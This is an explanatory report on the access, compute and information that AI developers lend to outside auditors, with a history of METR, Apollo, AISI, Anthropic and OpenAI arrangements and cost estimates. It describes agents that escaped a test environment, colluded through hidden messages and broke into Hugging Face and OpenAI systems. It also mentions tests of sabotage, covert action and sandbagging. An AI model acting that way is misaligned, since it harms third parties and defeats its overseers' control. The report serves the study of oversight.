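# Why AI developers hesitate to share compute and model access with outside auditors

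## What auditors ask AI developers to lend

Companies that train advanced AI models sometimes let outside organisations test those models for dangerous abilities or check the companies' safety claims. Testers need the company's consent because only the company holds the model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, did not get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

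Around the same time, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Governments can also obstruct testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports later that month that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had examined them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October.

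AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models and control access to them. Auditors, or evaluators, are outside people or organisations that test those models or check developers' safety claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that serious auditing needs "deep, secure access to non-public information", and observe that developers who grant such access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Disputes over access can arise even after a contract is signed. In December 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, argued publicly over how much Apollo could examine (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026).

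### Access to the model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turns a text into a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Along the way, it computes layers of intermediate values, called activations. A paying customer normally sees only the finished text. Auditors may ask to see more, and they describe the level of access in terms from software testing. Later writers have mostly kept the definitions given in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

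| Level of access | What the auditor can do | Tests that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches for inputs that make the model misbehave |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as word probabilities or some activations | Attacks that word probabilities guide |
| White-box | See the weights, activations and gradients (how the output would shift if each number shifted slightly), and retrain the model | Attacks that follow the gradients, study of the model's internal mechanisms, retraining to bring out dormant abilities |

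Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once, while one who can read the model's word probabilities can learn how likely the answer is from a single query.

The categories of access are less distinct than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any procedure on the model through an interface but not copy the weights. They also count fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a chosen set of examples, as white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) instead counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and reserves the white-box label for access that also lets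 auditors rewrite the rule by which training adjusts the model. A developer's promise of "grey-box access" is therefore imprecise, since it may or may not include fine-tuning.

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block certain inputs and outputs. If such a model declines to help design a weapon, the auditor learns that the refusal worked that time but little about whether the model could help. Auditors therefore also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the refusal training, or ask the developer to switch the filters off. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access, since the auditor still sees only outputs. A helpful-only model is among the riskier things to lend because, as they point out, a malicious evaluator could use one to prepare a cyberattack.

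Auditors also want checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, suggested some years ago that developers offer these, along with logins that give deeper access than a customer's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a newer reason to share them. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer's own staff use a model, long before release. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

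### Compute, staff time and information

Every query uses computing power, or compute. Developers usually lend it as tokens, meaning free or subsidised use of the model through the interface that software customers pay for (the API). When AISI set OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a simulated company network, the median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The price of one run is modest, but the total grows because an evaluation repeats such runs over many tasks. The model version was harder to obtain than the compute, because the institute ran the test with the model's safeguards off.

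Some audit work needs chip-hours on the developer's own machines. A chip-hour is one specialised processor running for one hour. Fine-tuning a closed model, for example, means training it further on the developer's servers, because the weights do not leave them. A developer can also pay for outside cloud computing. The auditor can use this for its own analysis, such as training a small program to detect lies in the model's answers, but not to run a model it does not possess. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use the terms slightly differently. They count the auditor's queries as "data" and use "compute" only for the size of the auditor's analysis program, and they find that one resource can sometimes make up for a shortage of another.

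Evaluation capacity is the staff, testing software and calendar time that an evaluation uses, and the developer has to supply whatever the auditor doesn't. Anthropic once said that working with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, took "significant science and engineering support on our end". *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to this remark because Anthropic had not explained it. A commenter who had taken part in the work partly explained it, saying that METR wanted the model to run fast and without interruption while Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served it, and that both organisations were growing so quickly that their contact people kept changing.

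Auditors get little calendar time because evaluation competes with the launch date. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The last resource is non-public information, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues sort it into training data, the settings under which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. This information helps auditors interpret their results. For instance, an auditor who can see the developer's standing instructions to the model can tell whether it failed a question because it lacked the ability or because those instructions told it not to answer. What developers share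 ranges from full reports to a single assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, lists documentation, data, code and models as the minimum a thorough evaluation may need, and notes that commenters named lack of access as a chief barrier to holding AI companies accountable.

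An embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with some of the access its staff have, asks for most of this at once. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list for the evaluators it admitted in November 2026. The list includes checkpoints, source code, training data, conversations with engineers, and tools and compute for independent tests.

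### Auditors, researchers and rivals

The same login can go to very different borrowers, and a developer has different reasons to hesitate over each.

Developers worry that an auditor's verdict may be unfavorable and may become public. Charnock and colleagues add a less obvious concern, that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Independent researchers want to study the model or use it for other work, rather than judge the company. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) was early to note that developers had closed off their models, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse, and had shut out safety researchers as a result. Someone who studies a model wants fine-tuning, a view of its internals, and perhaps the ability to write the opening words of its reply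 and see how it continues. Someone who uses a model to speed up research mostly wants the strongest one available, without filters that interrupt the work. Here the developer worries about misuse and about the number of requests, since granting access to one group invites requests from others.

A rival firm may want the model in order to copy it, and ordinary API access already helps with that. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use such access to infer a model's characteristics or to distil it, which means training another model on its answers. Few people propose that developers lend to competitors, but the fear of a leak to competitors affects the other two cases.

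METR audits models and also does research that AI could speed up, so saying that METR "has access" to a model doesn't specify whether it may only examine the model or may also use it for that research.

### Lending, selling and giving

A developer sells access to a model when it offers tokens at a posted price to anyone who accepts its terms. The customer gets the public version. A developer gives a model away when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to control who uses it or to withdraw it. Lending falls between selling and giving. The developer lets a named borrower use the model for a stated purpose and a limited time, often below the market price, without transferring the weights.

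The word "lend" suits some of these resources better than others. Once an auditor has used a chip-hour, it can't be returned to the customer or research team that might have had it, so lent compute is a conditional gift. Access is more like a loan, because the developer can revoke it. A reader's comment under METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) cites a footnote in which METR concedes that participating companies could have left the exercise silently at any time. After access ends, the auditor still knows how the safeguards work and where they fail, although a contract can forbid it to disclose this and the developer can insist on redacting confidential passages before a report is published.

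### Why outsiders cannot simply buy access

Tokens for released models are on sale, so an auditor with a budget might seem to need no loan. Cleo Nardo, in *Model access for third-parties*, a post on LessWrong in July 2026, gave the fullest account of why a budget does not suffice. Nardo uses "model access gap" for the distance between what a developer's employees can use and what outside researchers and auditors can use, and lists five causes, the most serious first:

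1. Non-release. The developer never offers its best model to the public, or offers it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.
2. Deployment lag. The model does go on sale, but employees have had it for weeks or months by then.
3. Safeguards. Outsiders get a model that refuses certain work, while employees may have one that does not.
4. Cost and rate limits. The price is too high, or the developer caps how much one customer may use.
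5. Elicitation techniques. Employees can fine-tune the model for their own tasks and outsiders cannot.

Let *U(T)* be the factor by which the best model at time *T* speeds up research, and suppose outsiders use models *δ* months older. The insiders' advantage is then *U(T)/U(T − δ)*. If *U* grows exponentially, as *e^(gT)*, the advantage is constant at *e^(gδ)*. If *U* grows faster than that, the same delay gives insiders a larger advantage each year. Nardo takes figures from a published forecast. In June 2028 the best internal model speeds up software research 2.8 times and a model three months older perhaps 2 times, a ratio of 1.4. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, and the ratio is above 9. This growth depends on the forecast of faster-than-exponential progress, and Nardo expects the figures to overstate the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than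 software research.

Readers disputed the ranking, mainly because it put safeguards third. Nardo thought safeguards were not yet hampering anyone. A researcher on AI control (methods for getting safe work out of models that may not be trustworthy) replied that safeguards against hacking had recently been "a huge issue". Another reader, who works on strategy, said safeguards often blocked them when they were only reviewing documents. Someone from Apollo said it had no access to Anthropic's Fable model without the filters that restrict AI research, whereas METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with such restrictions off.

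Part of the disagreement arises because Nardo has in mind a borrower who wants to use the model. An auditor would order the list differently. Safeguards hide the abilities the auditor is trying to measure, and a cap on queries can leave too few results for a statistically sound conclusion, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Fine-tuning, which Nardo puts last, is one of the main ways to find out what a model could do if misused. Non-release stays at the top for either borrower, though events since July have only partly borne it out, since developers have kept selling new models to the public while reserving some, like Mythos 5.1, for partners.

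Cost comes fourth because Nardo thinks outsiders could cover it. If developers offered their best internal models without a mark-up, philanthropic funders could probably pay the bill, which may run to billions of dollars. On that view, finding the money is easier than finding a developer willing to make the offer.

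## What developers have shared with outside evaluators

Developers have given outside testers access to unreleased models since 2023. The first arrangements were small and informal, but by late 2026 a few evaluators had a laptop and a desk inside the company. METR took part in most of these arrangements, so it has the longest record of which developers cooperate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR carried out twelve of them in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need their developers' help.

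METR accepts no payment from developers for this work, but it does accept model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

### Pilots and short tests, 2023 to 2025

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and its first entry covers GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team some non-public access and some compute credits. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR later described this work as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", not audits, to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the large developers and would warn the public if it saw anything alarming.

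The pilots were also technically limited, because the testers had worked with an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one launched and had not fine-tuned it. The same post quotes an earlier statement that nobody could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities until the team had tested that version and done its own fine-tuning.

Developers shared little more with outside evaluators for over a year. METR's list has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. In May 2024, the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found that outside evaluators had little access to models before release. Its writer accepted that deep access might take substantial engineering work, but could not see why ordinary API access would, even to a version without the safety filters.

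Government bodies then began to get regular access to models. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. In November 2024 it published its first evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it ran jointly with its British counterpart, now AISI. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the two institutes tested the model's biological, hacking and software skills and compared the results with those of the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models. Anthropic had also worked with the British institute before releasing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

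By 2025 OpenAI was giving outside evaluators the kinds of model versions that the GPT-4 testers had lacked. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. It named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs as its partners.

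METR said publicly that it had tested o3 and the related model o4-mini in a hurry compared with the earlier o1, and that it would expect higher scores if it could put more work into drawing out the models' abilities. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A few months later, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 as part of a wider round of outside tests, in which OpenAI had other teams examine deception, attempts to escape oversight, laboratory planning and hacking.

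Besides time, evaluators wanted to read the model's reasoning. Recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers usually keep the raw version from customers. An evaluator who can read it may see that a model suspects a test or has considered cheating, even when the answer gives no sign of either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models, playing a research assistant at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. AISI could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of GPT-5, the only OpenAI model in the study.

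When the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it also could not verify the final version of the safeguards, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported.

Anthropic, meanwhile, had begun to share information as well as models. In 2025 it wrote a "sabotage risk report" assessing the danger that its models might work against it, and asked METR to review the argument. For the review, published in October 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had also given an outside safety researcher the same model access as its own employees, for research rather than an audit. The researcher's public message about the arrangement went through Anthropic's communications team first.

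### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

Most of these arrangements concerned one model close to its launch. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies, including models available only to their staff. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a developer could start running without human knowledge or permission, and it designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, regardless of launch dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

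Each company gave METR its most capable internal model or models at the time, with raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some of its reports for approval.

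METR made substantial concessions to get four companies to agree. A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail was removed without notice.

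METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It contested few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central.

Four large rival developers gave outside evaluators access to their best internal models at the same time, which had not happened before. But the terms let a company refuse with almost no consequences. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, the public report would not show it.

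### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test on thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred of these joined the attack. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate the live incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, documents the terms of that investigation in unusual detail.

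Three people did the work: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they take steps to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
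7. Did the test itself encourage the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had published the day before as a guide to such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The scope excluded several matters, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry worked. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

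That end date mattered because the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that this later episode was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. The interview appears in the Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They were first given two days, and OpenAI then invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Cotra told the New York Times that the team did not learn important things about how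 the agents had organised themselves until the final day. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, METR's published account would have been less complete and in places wrong.

OpenAI gave the team free API credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its strong models. METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $22,000 per researcher per day. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. It also switched off the filters that had blocked analysis of hacking.

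The team needed so much compute because it had little time. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, so they had AI agents read them and stayed until ten at night checking the results. METR warns that the agents made errors, some of which the team took a while to notice.

OpenAI was more restrictive with other kinds of access. The outside researchers could not query the main model involved, an unreleased system that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The outside team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI limited the published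 report to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version.

METR knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It admits that this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working under those terms, at the most advanced of three levels of access.

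| Tier | What evaluators receive | Publication | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions | Nobody named so far |
| Top | Access close to an employee's | As in the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's rule that employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the risk of misaligned models. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions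 in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic also listed what it expects of an outside evaluator of its strongest models:

- the expertise to notice when a test is failing, for instance because the model is only pretending to be well behaved;
- financial and operational independence from the company under evaluation;
- enough access, which extends to how the company trained a model and how its safeguards work;
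- freedom to publish.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs permission before it publishes. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider wider access and publication rights for SecureBio afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

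The generous terms cover one organisation, which Anthropic chose and had worked with for three years. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR's access has already produced results that the public can only partly check. In November, METR published a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. As thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions.

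### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's September proposal by promising on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

| Assessor | Task | Extent | What OpenAI supplies |
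|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Six people for four months, ending in two reports | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, approved researchers, tools and compute |
| METR | What misbehaviour arose in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and did OpenAI's own tests miss any? | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records, "agreed" resources |
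| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers, tools and compute |
| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal during training? | Training runs as they proceed | Internal models and systems, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |

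Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Many researchers look there for the origins of cheating, so METR's assignment is serious, though narrow.

thezvi quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo and Transluce "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". That sets the amount by what the tests require and puts no fixed budget on them.

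The arrangement with Goodfire is different because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work and added that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Critics immediately said that none of this amounted to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio carried the NPR report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at the company contacts them, they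 must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx valued conversations with employees because they "help you find your blind spots", and a list of approved contacts is poorly suited to that purpose.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found further limits in the announcements. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. It may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

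Three former OpenAI safety researchers went further and accused the company of retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired them over what it described as improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. They may well be aggrieved, but they also know the subject first-hand. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was happening, given Altman's public promise.

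OpenAI answered that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can request an official statement on something they have heard informally. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company described the access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and linked the programme to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. thezvi noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

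The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Employees don't need approval to speak to a colleague, and they can read what colleagues write to one another. thezvi was critical but still thought the partners were credible and the investigations valuable. He thought the larger omission was that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The argument continued in December with a public dispute between OpenAI and Apollo.

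### Google, Meta and xAI

Fewer outsiders have described what they received from the other large American developers. Google and Meta both joined METR's exercise in early 2026, so both have given access to their best internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR also says it has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies gave it access and tokens, but its list of published model evaluations includes none of their models.

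Meta has also worked with Apollo Research, whose *Scheming research* includes a May 2026 assessment of Meta's model Muse Spark. The assessment covered sabotage, covert actions and whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests. According to El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?*, Google gave the US government early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, in an arrangement described as voluntary, and planned to collect the testers' comments before a general release.

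The evidence is most limited for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. METR says xAI has supplied access and tokens, but xAI was not one of the four participants in the Frontier Risk Report, and METR's list of evaluation reports includes none on its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists xAI as a signatory of the White House accord, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The accord commits them to independent evaluations.

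These companies may have allowed more testing than the public knows about, since an evaluator under contract may have no right to report it. But the embedded evaluators whose terms are public all work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What developers lend readily and what they guard

Developers share tokens more readily than other kinds of access. Six have given tokens to METR, but only OpenAI and Anthropic appear as partners in its published evaluations. When METR's researchers asked OpenAI for faster processing, OpenAI raised their allowance tenfold in under three weeks. Outsiders in the 2026 arrangements complained about time, whom they could talk to and what they could publish. Too little compute was not the main complaint in any of them.

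Since 2025 developers have regularly given evaluators temporary access to checkpoints, launch candidates and versions with the filters off, and in 2026 they also shared models they had not yet released. But Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, and METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI said its own staff couldn't either.

OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning text in early 2026, but the British institute did not have it when it tested GPT-5. Even when OpenAI let METR read all of the text, it allowed only a small part to be published.

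Developers are most protective of information about how they build their models and how their staff work. Anthropic does not share its architecture with METR even at the top tier of access. OpenAI's assessors cannot read Slack or speak freely with whoever approaches them, and METR had to request data from OpenAI's systems that an employee might have searched for directly. Giving auditors this access would use almost no computing power, though interviews take staff time. A login to an internal message system costs far less than the $400,000 of credits that OpenAI gave METR for six days of work. A shortage of compute therefore cannot fully explain what developers withhold.

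Two comparisons help separate a developer's own reasons for limiting access from its doubts about the evaluator. METR has something close to an employee's access at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. In one study, the British institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. Each comparison involves the same evaluator, so its reputation or competence cannot explain the difference. The difference might come from the developer's policy, its circumstances at the time, or the terms the two sides negotiated.

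The public record probably makes developers look more willing to share access than they are, because it consists mostly of cases that somebody announced, and refusals are rarely announced. The British institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 became known through press reports, and if a company had walked out of METR's exercise in March, there would have been no public record of it.

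## What lending compute and staff time costs a developer

Lending compute to an auditor has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use the developer could have made of it. A developer that lends 300 chips for a week pays the same rent and electricity as it would have anyway, so its accounts may show hardly any extra expense. But during that week the chips don't serve customers or run the company's own experiments.

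### The price of a scarce chip-hour

Suppose a developer signed a long contract for chips at $2 an hour, and the market price has since risen to $3. If it lends an hour to an auditor and has to rent a replacement, the loan costs it $3, even though its contract price is still $2. Rents for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to almost $3 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Many buyers were then paying less than the going rate under fixed-price contracts from the previous two years.

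Lending chips costs a developer their market rental price only if it can rent replacements. If it can't, the loan displaces other work, and the cost is the value of that work, which may be far above the market price. Lending chips that would otherwise sit idle costs almost nothing.

Chips were hard to get for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for AI chips at cloud providers, driven partly by demand for Anthropic's coding tools. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, blamed the shortage for outages at Anthropic and for OpenAI's decision to cancel some products. By late summer, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI was warning that the speed of its experiments might increasingly depend on the supply of compute as well as the skill of its AI agents.

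Published rents vary considerably. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 deals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relayed figures showing that rents for the newer B200 had more than doubled since January, whereas the Taiwanese report had them rising only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Rents rose in both reports, although chips normally lose value as they age.

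### The lending condition

A developer gains by lending when

*B > h·v + s·w*

Here *B* is the benefit to the developer, *h* the number of chip-hours it lends, *s* the hours its staff spend on the audit, and *v* and *w* the values of a chip-hour and a staff hour in their best other uses. *B* includes useful findings, compliance with any law that requires an audit, and trust. Brundage and colleagues argue that customers, investors and insurers need a reliable way to check that a developer's safeguards exist, and that independent audits would let them invest in AI and use it with more confidence. The right-hand side counts only compute and staff so far; leaks and bad publicity would add to it.

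In a hypothetical example, an auditor asks for 50,000 chip-hours, which is about 300 chips for a week, and 200 hours of staff time. If a chip-hour is worth $6 to the developer and a staff hour is worth $500, the compute costs $300,000 and the staff time costs $100,000, for a total of $400,000. If the developer values the audit at $500,000, it should lend both.

Now let *v*, the value of a chip-hour, double to $12, perhaps because the company has started a large training run and cannot rent more chips. The compute costs $600,000 and the total rises to $700,000, so the developer should refuse, even though the audit is as useful as before. The developer breaks even when a chip-hour is worth $8.

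The invented prices are close to real ones. Six dollars is slightly above the August rent for a B200. METR (2026) priced skilled labour at $150 an hour in its study of the cost of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day, at customer prices. Over an eight-hour day, that adds $300 an hour, for a total of $450.

Developers mostly lend tokens, which can cost them less than the list price. Leaked accounts put OpenAI's gross margin at 43 per cent in 2025, according to the software vendor Arize, so a dollar of sales cost the company about 57 cents to supply. At that rate, the $400,000 of credits that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation cost OpenAI roughly $230,000, provided it had spare capacity. If its servers were full, the investigators' requests displaced paying customers or its own researchers, and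 the cost was at least the full $400,000.

### What an evaluation costs

Single runs are cheap. When Britain's AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens on a hacking task, it reported that runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attack on a simulated network with a 100-million-token limit cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Some estimates are far higher. One put a 100-million-token attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $12,500, but Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this charges every token at the output price. At the input price, the same number of tokens costs $2,500.

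A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, six at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 to run nine models once each through nine sets of agent tasks. A single pass gives little evidence of reliability. On one well-known test, an agent that succeeded 60 per cent of the time on one attempt succeeded only 25 per cent of the time when it had to do so eight times in a row. Eight passes through the whole project would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 for each model. The article also puts the cost of PaperBench, a harder test in which an agent must reproduce twenty research papers from scratch, at about $9,500 a pass.

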